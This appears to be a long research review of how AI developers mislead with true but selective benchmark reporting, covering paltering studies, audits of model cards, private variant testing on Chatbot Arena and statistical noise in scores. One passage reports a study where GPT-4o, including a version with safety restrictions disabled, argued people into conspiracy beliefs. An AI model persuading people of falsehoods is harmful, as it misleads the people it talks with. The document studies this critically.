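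In a later experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated by online chat, and half of the buyers were told to palter, meaning to mislead with true statements. Of the sellers facing these buyers, 83% wrongly expected residential building, compared with 38% of those whose buyers were told to be honest. Among buyers who closed a deal, those told to palter made $1.6 million (16%) more. But 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% in the other group. The $1.6 million figure is therefore true but selective, because when failed negotiations are included, the two groups earned almost the same, $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

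The paper's discussion has a smaller problem with denominators. It describes 49% of the 51 buyers told to be honest as having behaved dishonestly. That 49% is 25 buyers, of whom ten paltered and four lied. The other eleven include eight whom the seller never asked about the land.

Palterers and their targets judged the same behaviour differently. In the chat experiment, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning about the commercial plans. In another experiment, participants who learned that a buyer had paltered trusted that buyer no more than one who had lied. The gap in honesty ratings makes it plausible that staff who make a selective benchmark chart believe it is honest, while a customer who later finds the missing scores feels cheated.

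### Doubts about one author's data

Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors. Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, reported evidence of fraud in four studies from papers that Gino co-wrote, and said that perhaps dozens of her papers contain fake data. Gino denies wrongdoing. A group of her co-authors, including Maurice Schweitzer, who also co-wrote the paltering paper, then set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for each study.

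Todd Rogers, Michael Norton and Schweitzer all say in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, the entry on the paltering paper, that Gino helped collect data for only one of the eight studies, the survey of executives. Richard Zeckhauser answered "don't know" for all eight. Rogers still has the survey's raw data and has posted them online.

The website publishes such answers without vetting them, and they come from people with a stake in the paper. They show where the data came from but don't verify the data. If the answers are right, the doubts affect the 52% figure and the other survey results, but not the negotiation experiments. The evidence that paltering works is therefore stronger than the evidence for how common it is.

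### Does truth have an advantage?

Some experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025; preprint title *Truth Wins*), people and language models wrote messages that were meant to be either true or false. The messages were meant to persuade in two of the four experiments and to attract attention in the other two. Across 4,607 participants, the messages meant to be true were more persuasive, and people were more willing to share them. A message's persuasiveness depended mainly on how true it seemed, while willingness to share it depended more on positive emotion and social engagement.

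This counts against the idea that lies are naturally more convincing. But the experiments compared true messages with false ones, and a palter is a true message. If people are persuaded by what seems true, a writer who wants to mislead has good reason to use accurate statements, which will also pass a fact-check. The result is compatible with the finding by Allen and colleagues that lying added nothing when the slant was held constant.

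The advantage of truth is also smaller, or absent, in other settings. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 100 students to each record one video about a real news event and one about an invented event. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. The 193 online viewers, who were paid for guessing correctly, actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones.

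That mistaken expectation affects what people choose to say. In a further experiment with 276 students, a false video earned twice as much as a true one. When students were paid only if a viewer believed them, 33% chose to lie, compared with 81% when payment did not depend on being believed. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that needing to persuade makes people more truthful, because they overestimate how persuasive the truth is. The students could not choose which true facts to show, a choice that gives people a way to be believed and still leave a favourable impression.

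*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,724 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. A version with its safety restrictions disabled was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it, and the standard version had very similar effects. Participants rated the model more positively when it argued for the conspiracy. Truth may make a short written message more persuasive, but it gave no visible advantage in these conversations.

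### From news readers to expert readers

None of these experiments tested readers of benchmark tables or system cards. The people misled were members of the public or students, and the executives reported only on how they mislead others. Deciding how far the results apply to a safety researcher or a regulator therefore requires judgement.

The same mechanism probably affects experts who read AI reports. Rogers and colleagues argue that palterers exploit a conversational norm by which people expect an answer to be relevant to the question. The landowner assumes that the buyer's past projects are relevant to the buyer's plans. An expert who reads "Scores 65%, up from 40%" likewise assumes that both models had the same number of attempts, since the comparison would otherwise be pointless. Knowing statistics doesn't correct that assumption, though knowing that developers sometimes compare scores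 from different settings might.

Training in how to read charts may not help much. A study of COVID-19 charts on Twitter (Lisnic et al., CHI 2023) found that cherry-picking often appears in charts that break no design rule. A reader can check a benchmark chart for a cut-off axis or distorted bars, find neither, and still not know which benchmarks were left out. The study examined the charts and the posts around them, so it is evidence of how people mislead with charts, but it did not measure how many readers were misled.

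The lesson about headlines should also apply to some audiences for AI reports. Most people who saw the *Tribune* headline never reached the paragraph on the uncertain cause of death. Similarly, a journalist or investor who sees only the launch chart is not helped by a caveat deep in the system card. A specialist who reads the whole document is better protected, if it includes the caveat.

The effect sizes from these experiments do not apply to AI reports. A 1.5-point drop in the intention to get vaccinated cannot be converted into an error in an official's estimate of how dangerous a model is. A frightening story about a doctor's death also provokes emotions that a table of scores hardly provokes. The argument about exposure changes too, because misleading one official who decides whether a model may be sold can matter more than misleading a million people who glance at a chart.

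Experts can also ask questions. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which the seller of a computer knew that its hard drive was faulty, and buyers who did not ask directly never found out. In their final experiment, participants who imagined paltering judged themselves more harshly when the buyer had asked about the problem than when they had volunteered the misleading statement. But the landowners asked the right question, and nearly all of them were still fooled by the palter because they accepted a reply that did not answer it. "How many attempts did each model get per task?" is harder to evade than "Is the new model much better?"

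Experience may make expert readers more sceptical of false statements, but perhaps not of true ones that mislead. In a talk in Allen and Orchinik's *Beyond Misinformation* (2025), Reed Orchinik reports that people's tendency to assume information is true weakens or even reverses where much of the information is not credible. Readers of AI reports rarely meet a false score, so if their trust depends on how many false statements they find, it will stay high.

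Researchers could settle much of this by giving each expert reader one of four versions of the launch announcement in the forty-task example. The first version would give the one-attempt scores for both models, 45% and 40%. The second would read "Scores 65%, up from 40%", the third would add a footnote about the five attempts, and the fourth would falsely state that the new model scored 65% with one attempt. Every reader would then estimate the gain with one attempt each. Comparing the second group with the first would measure the effect of the palter. The third group would show how much a footnote reduces that effect, and the fourth would show whether a lie misleads readers more.

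The number of readers needed depends on how strongly selection affects them. Researchers would need about 390 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who overestimate the gain, at the 5% significance level. Recruiting that many is easy among the public but hard among professional AI evaluators. If the palter moved experts' estimates as strongly as it moved the landowners' prices, about ten per version would be enough.

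## Audits of what AI developers' reports leave out

Researchers measure how often AI reports leave out facts by listing the items a good report should contain and checking real reports against the list. These audits have found large gaps, especially in how developers describe their test settings. Some of the published rates depend heavily on the auditors' choice of sample or denominator, so they need careful reading.

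### Three reports on chemical and biological risks

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked every chemical or biological benchmark in three of the most detailed reports of the time against STREAM, a 28-item reporting checklist for such tests. At most 23 items apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, tests graded by people and tests graded by software have different items.

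For most tests, two of the three researchers separately marked each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Only one researcher made the first assessment of Google's report. All three then discussed every judgment and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the results.

| Report | Date (2025) | Items at least partly satisfied | A strength |
|---|---|---|---|
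| OpenAI o3 | 16 April | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Explains clearly how OpenAI changed a test of laboratory protocols |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Gives a threshold for each benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labels its confidence intervals on a virology test |

Developers could close many of these gaps by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one report had a test that at least partly met the item, and for eight of those, a test met it fully. On the virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

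None of the reports satisfied the other seven items. These include an example question from the test, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The lack of a full account of elicitation matters most when a model gets a low, reassuring score on a test for dangerous abilities.

In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that the new model was no better at a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI did state which version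 it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier version might not reveal a difference between the two models.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. That result is more worrying than an improvement over the previous Gemini. But the added baseline is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, as the researchers disclose.

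Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether a correct answer was a textbook fact or a plan. A benchmark this small is also imprecise, since a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

These three developers were among the most open on this subject, so the results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is. The results also predate STREAM, so no developer was ignoring an agreed standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

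### Settings missing from 100,000 results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit of public benchmark results. Its database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). Software fills the database from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers' contributions, then checks which fields are empty.

The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, the only such settings are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the settings also include the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, both of which were missing every time.

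For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. An empty field does not prove that the developer withheld the setting, because the software may count a temperature given in an appendix as missing if nobody copied it into the database.

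The same problem affects another headline figure, that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation, or three of 28 fields. A separate program has written descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and these descriptions fill most of the fields. Among the benchmarks reported for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description are 93% complete and those without are 11% complete. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks have no description, the median falls among them, however well their creators documented them elsewhere. The low median is therefore probably due more to gaps in the database than to poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators.

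Reuel and colleagues also report that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only the developer or only outsiders have published results. In most of these cases the results come from outsiders, so the figure does not measure how many of the developers' claims went unchecked. Results from the developer alone are most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. However, developers' internal safety tests are unlikely to be in such a database.

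In the paper, scores differ by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs that several parties report on, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which different organisations' scores on the same metric could be compared. The second figure, which appears in the introduction, is the better measure of disagreement between comparable scores. But a reader who sees only "51.9%" won't learn that it represents 94 cases in a database of 100,000 results.

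Some of the disagreements may also be false alarms. The threshold doesn't allow for chance, and the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a check of 200 names. In one case, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

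### Developers' own tests and outside tests

Outsiders also reported on AI's social impacts in more detail than developers did. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Reviewers scored each source on bias, privacy, environmental costs and four other social impacts. For each impact, a source got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62.

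Much of that gap may come from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies of each impact by name and kept mainly peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. A paper found by searching for "bias" will almost certainly evaluate bias, while a release report covers a whole model and gets a zero for every impact it leaves out. A fairer comparison would exclude developers' reports that don't evaluate the impact in question, and would show whether developers describe their tests less well or just test fewer things.

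The low scores still show gaps in what developers report. Only 12% of developers' reports mentioned the workers who label data and moderate content. Outsiders cannot supply this information because only the developer knows who did the work and on what terms. The same is largely true of training costs and energy use.

### Is reporting getting worse?

The social-impact study finds that reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The evidence is strong for environmental costs, where average scores fell from between 1.4 and 2.3 in the last three quarters of 2022 to between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. The trend is less clear for bias. Meta's score fell from 3 for its early models to 1 for Llama 4, but the average across all developers in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.09, the highest since early 2023. Many of the quarterly averages before 2023 cover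 four models or fewer.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Some of the 17-point fall may come from changes in method, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and scored a different set of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped publishing a particular fact. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

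Transparency scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that the seven companies that prepared their own submissions scored considerably higher than the six whose information the researchers compiled.

The total score is little help in judging whether a benchmark chart is misleading. Only about nine of the 100 indicators concern test results, and none of their definitions includes confidence intervals or the number of attempts. On those indicators, the researchers found that companies usually publish their evaluations but often give too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from ability and how much from the model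 having seen the answers.

### Late and missing reports

Checklist audits need a report to check, so they tend to miss developers that publish none. Reed and colleagues excluded companies that had published nothing on their main models or too little to assess, so their results don't cover the worst omissions. The transparency index does include such companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce them.

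xAI has since published more. In a September 2026 post on the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. That model came out in August 2026, so people had used several generations of Grok without it.

Lateness is harder to spot in an audit, because a late report scores the same on a checklist as a punctual one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in late March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June. In the first weeks, users had benchmark scores but no safety report, and could not tell whether Google was still testing, had bad results or was just slow with the paperwork. A later report can answer that question, but not in time for someone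 who had to decide in April whether to build the model into a product.

Calling a model "experimental" may justify a shorter report if few people have access. It is a weaker excuse when the public can use the model, because the label doesn't reduce the risks.

### Long reports and short summaries

Length is now a problem in many developers' reports. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or around two hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a website that turns such documents into trading cards and covers 28 models. It lists the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, the longest of OpenAI's in the collection.

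The extra length has not made models easy to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some documents report dozens of quantitative tests while others report only a handful, and that developers often test different things. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may run different subsets of its tasks or allow the model different amounts of reasoning.

The summary of a long document can also mislead even if the full document leaves nothing out. If the note about five attempts in the forty-task example appeared on page 140 of a system card, an auditor would mark the number of attempts as disclosed, but someone who read only the summary would miss it. Grossman's worry that disclosure laws would lead sellers to bury buyers in irrelevant material also applies to voluntary reports.

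More tests also give the developer more results to choose from. Suppose a developer tests a new model and an older one on benchmarks of 400 tasks each, and both models have a true success rate of 50% on every benchmark. By chance, the new model will score higher on some benchmarks and lower on others. If the developer runs 12 benchmarks and puts the five largest gains in the summary, those gains will average about 3 points. With 60 benchmarks, they will average about 6 points. Every figure in the summary is correct, but the full table further down shows that the new model is no better overall.

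An independent summary does not have the developer's bias, but it still has to leave things out. The Free Systems card for GPT-6 Astra has a capability rating of 99 at the top, which cannot show the test settings. The card also reports that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes, a useful qualification that a launch chart could easily omit.

### What a gap can mean

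A missing item does not always mislead, but a simple count of missing items gives every omission equal weight. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fill some gaps by copying details, such as the number of questions, from the paper that introduced the benchmark. A specialist can look these up, so leaving them out does little harm. Omitting the number of attempts is much worse because readers have no way to recover it.

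Developers may also have good reasons to withhold details, such as security or the risk that a published question ends up in later models' training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed, and letting an independent party review and vouch for the full elicitation details. They counted an item as satisfied if the developer said it was withholding details for security and a third party had confirmed those details.

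The most serious limit on using these audits to detect cherry-picking is that auditors see only the tests developers chose to publish. Reed and colleagues could check how well Anthropic described each benchmark in its report, but not whether Anthropic had run others and dropped them. A developer could publish its three most favourable tests in perfect detail and get full marks. The website of the audit database, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, treats an empty field as "a claim not made" rather than an error, but adds that omitting a safety benchmark is itself informative. The omission is informative only if readers have some reason to think the developer ran the benchmark.

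Interviews can show why developers leave information out, which checklists cannot. For the social-impact study, Reuel and colleagues interviewed a few people who work at model developers. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies did not want to look bad on the environment, so "they just don't report anything". These remarks are evidence that some omissions are deliberate. But other interviewees blamed a lack of good methods or staff, and one said that companies often run such evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Under either of these explanations, a company may have no result to hide. The study records a zero whatever the reason, and there were too few interviews to show which reason is most common.

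## Re-analyses of published benchmark scores

An audit can show that a report omits the number of attempts, but not whether the omission changed the result. Finding out requires recovering the missing figure or rerunning the test. When researchers have done this, some results were smaller than claimed and others were too small for the benchmark to measure, although one large comparison found no evidence of strategic reporting.

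### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to estimate a strength β for each AI model. Under this model, the chance that model i beats model j is 1/(1+e^(βj−βi)). The site rescales the strengths to get its published scores, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

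Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. The site collects votes, privately shares the score with the developer and removes the model. Only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard, so a developer can test many variants, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few large companies used this system to pick their best scores. Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on the image leaderboard.

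These counts are estimates, because a model's replies about its identity can be wrong. Some of the Arena's experimental systems, for instance, replied that they were ChatGPT. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on one or two replies, though most rest on dozens. The count could also be too low, since the researchers could not identify another 14 codenamed models.

Arena replied that the practice was neither secret nor reserved for favourites. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the published policy had not made this clear. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its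 own product.

### How much the best variant gains

The scores of Meta's 27 variants are not public, so outsiders can only estimate how much Meta could have gained by choosing among them. Singh and colleagues used a simulation and two real tests, and Arena responded with its own simulation.

| Estimate | Variants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Singh and colleagues | 20, differing in quality | Best score about 50 points higher |
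| Real test by Singh and colleagues | 2 identical copies | 1069 and 1052 |
| Real test by Singh and colleagues | 2 different versions of one model | 1097 and 1059 |
| Simulation by Arena | 50, with 3,000 votes | Best score about 11 points higher |

The first figure is the weakest. A summary box in the same paper puts the gain at about 100 points for only ten variants, and that cannot both be right and fit with a gain of 50 for 20 variants. The figure also depends on an assumption about how much the simulated variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that argues Arena's side, makes this objection and adds that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences in quality.

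Arena's 11-point figure covers only the gain from luck, and it is plausible. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so by the best-of-N formula, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high.

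In the test with identical copies, the two scores differ by 17 points. The better score is 8.5 points above their average, which is the fairer measure of what a developer gains by choosing it. Arena correctly pointed out that the two confidence intervals overlap, as one would expect from noise. This supports the researchers' argument, because noise of this size was enough to place four other models between two copies of the same model. Nine models ranked between the two different versions.

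Arena also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the winning variant is better for users in general and not just better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the 112% relative gain in the paper's abstract is weak evidence about Arena scores. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without getting better at general knowledge.

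### The ranked Llama 4 and the released one

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison reproduced, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second on the leaderboard, but the public could not download the experimental version. The version Meta released ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

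The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted for style, that version fell from second place to fifth. The released version dropped to 32nd, but many models had nearly equal scores, and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. A fall of 30 places can therefore overstate the difference in quality.

Meta's sentence was accurate, and the words "experimental chat version" disclosed the substitution to anyone who understood them. Willison, a specialist, missed it at first. "I'm kicking myself for not reading the small print," he said in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

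Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun criticised Meta for several things in that interview, but outsiders rarely get even this much evidence about how a company chose its numbers.

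The evidence proves that Meta advertised one model with another's score, but not that it published the luckiest of the 27 variants it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes close to making the second claim in the abstract of its conference version, which describes a provider that tested 27 variants before "making one model public at the second position on the leaderboard". But the second-placed model was not the one that people could download, and without the private scores nobody can tell whether it was the best of the 27.

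### What Arena changed

Arena first promised to label a model "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a "preliminary" label to every model tested before release, regardless of the number of variants, but required only "enough" fresh votes to remove it. A developer that wants a model listed on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the two differ, which deals with the Llama 4 problem for these early listings.

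The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. It still lets developers test several variants and learn the results privately, and it does not require anyone to publish the number tested. Singh and colleagues had asked for every variant's score to be published permanently and for a public limit on variants, such as three at a time.

Votes collected after the developer chooses a variant make the number of variants less important, because the luck that decided the choice doesn't affect them. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the excess due to luck remains, whereas a score based only on the new votes would have none. Neither method corrects for a variant that the developer chose because its style wins votes.

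### Baselines reported too low

A developer or researcher can also exaggerate a gain by testing the older model badly. Chandak and colleagues (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, re-checked seven papers that compared models' scores before and after reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers. They found that the "before" scores were lower than other published results for the same models. In several cases the original model, tested properly, did better than the trained one.

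Suppose a model can solve 50% of a set of problems, but the grading software rejects many correct answers because they are in an unexpected format, so a paper reports a baseline of 35%. Training then teaches the model the expected format and a little mathematics, and the score rises to 52%. The paper reports a gain of 17 points, but 15 of them come from learning the format.

Using identical settings for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a grading rule can lower one model's score more than another's. When Llama 4 launched, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, did not accept multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". After it began to accept them, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's overall index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50.

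Error bars would not have revealed these problems, because repeating a badly configured test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The best protection is to compare the baseline with results from people who had a reason to make that model look good, such as its developer. Researchers who want to show that their training method works have less reason to improve the baseline's prompt.

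### Paired comparisons and clustered errors

Once both models have had a fair test, the next step is to check whether chance could explain the gap between their scores. Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which called for confidence intervals on benchmark scores, recommends two standard statistical methods that can change the answer in opposite directions.

The first is a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models on each question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the models' results have a correlation of ρ across questions, the standard error of the gap is

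SE(A−B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

If two models score 70% and 67% on the same 1,000 questions and their results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 4.1 points either way, so the 3-point lead could easily be chance. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends only 2.9 points either way, and the lead is barely statistically significant.

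The other method, clustered standard errors, deals with questions that come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The clustered error allows for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group. If every group has m questions, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the clustered error is about √(1+(m−1)r) times the ordinary one. If the 1,000 questions belong to 100 passages, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.3 within a passage, the interval grows from 2.9 points to 5.5 and the 3-point lead is no longer significant.

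To calculate a clustered standard error, readers need the per-question results and need to know which questions belong together. A developer can publish both in one file without revealing the questions.

### Comparisons scored by an AI judge

Many benchmarks ask open-ended questions and have an AI model grade the answers. A different grader might have favoured a different model, and Miller's methods do not cover this source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures the size of this error and checks how often researchers report the information readers need to account for it.

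Of 227 papers that compared systems scored by an AI judge, 19.8% stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation and 45.8% reported any uncertainty. The judge was named in 91.2% of the papers, and 70.0% gave the number of questions. A second AI model also coded the papers, and a person coded 30 of them without seeing the AI's answers. The human and AI figures for repetition were close, but the uncertainty rate is less certain because the abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%.

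Anand drew 320 papers from a pool of 628 and successfully coded 312, but the abstract describes an audit of 628 papers. One caption also gives the denominator as 92 papers instead of 227. The percentages give whole numbers of papers only with 227, so the 92 is probably left over from an earlier, smaller sample.

To find out how small an improvement such benchmarks can detect, Anand had nine AI judges grade answers from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt settings each. Every judge graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Because every judge graded every system on the same questions, Anand could separate the sources of variation. The error variance of a system's average score is

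σ²(sq)/n_q + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sqj)/(n_q × n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_q × n_j × n_r)

where n_q is the number of questions, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of repeats. The first term reflects systems doing better on some questions than on others, and the second reflects judges who favour particular systems. The third covers preferences that a judge shows only on certain questions, and the last covers random variation when the same judge grades the same answer again. The noise floor for a gap between two systems is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

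The second term does not contain n_q, so adding questions cannot reduce it. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, the floor with one judge is 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. Anand's variance estimates imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited questions. An error bar that accounts only for the choice of questions is too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 across the four question sets in the study.

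Anand found 17 papers that claimed improvements on MT-Bench. After conversion to the same scale, the median improvement was 0.17 points, and none exceeded the 0.54 points needed to distinguish an improvement from chance. The improvements may still be real, since even a true improvement of exactly 0.54 points would pass this threshold only half the time.

The floor of 0.54 may be too strict for some of these papers. The nine judges included one that Anand chose for being weak and another that was out of date. Elsewhere in the paper, Anand treats the six current judges as the main panel, and using only those six would lower the floor to roughly 0.4 if the other sources of variation stayed the same. The floor also describes a gap between two systems drawn from a varied group. A paper that compares a model with a slightly modified version of itself may face less noise, since a judge that scores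 one highly will probably score the other highly too. And a paper that claims only a higher score from one named judge does not have to allow for how other judges would score the systems. The median claim is so far below even the lower floor that most of the 17 probably remain uncertain, but the count of 17 out of 17 depends on Anand's choice of judges.

Judges agreed much more when Anand asked them which of two answers was better. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a larger effect than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. Researchers can remove most of this bias by running each comparison in both orders, but only 15.9% of the audited papers controlled the order.

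Repeating a test can also mislead. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical because the software was returning stored answers. Someone who missed this would have reported, in good faith, that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

Anand's data also bear on whether readers should treat missing details as a bad sign. Among papers that stated both the judge and the number of questions, 40% of the 35 claimed improvements exceeded the MT-Bench floor, compared with 24% of the 25 in other papers. The unravelling argument predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few claims, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +39 points. Most of the claims also came from benchmarks other than MT-Bench, whose floors may differ.

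### A test that found no strategic reporting

Most of these re-analyses started from results that somebody had reason to doubt, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked at the field more broadly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each AI model one capability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts a score of σ(α(C−D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%.

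If developers train their models for the benchmarks they publicise, or report scores strategically, their models should do better on those benchmarks than their general capability predicts. Ho and colleagues compared publicised benchmarks with others and found no statistically significant evidence of either practice. This is evidence against the view that launch charts are generally inflated, but its strength depends on how small an effect the test could have detected.

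A comparison based on this statistical model can show that some developers inflate their scores more than others, but it mostly can't detect inflation they all share. The model estimates a benchmark's difficulty only from the reported scores. If every developer inflated its score on a popular coding benchmark by five points, the model would rate the benchmark as slightly easier, and no score would look unusual.

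The data also leave out much of what a selective developer would hide. The dataset has fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for its 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A bad result a developer kept to itself is missing unless an outsider ran the same test. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings. Those scores can show whether a developer trained its model for a benchmark, but not whether its announcement used five attempts or a weak baseline.

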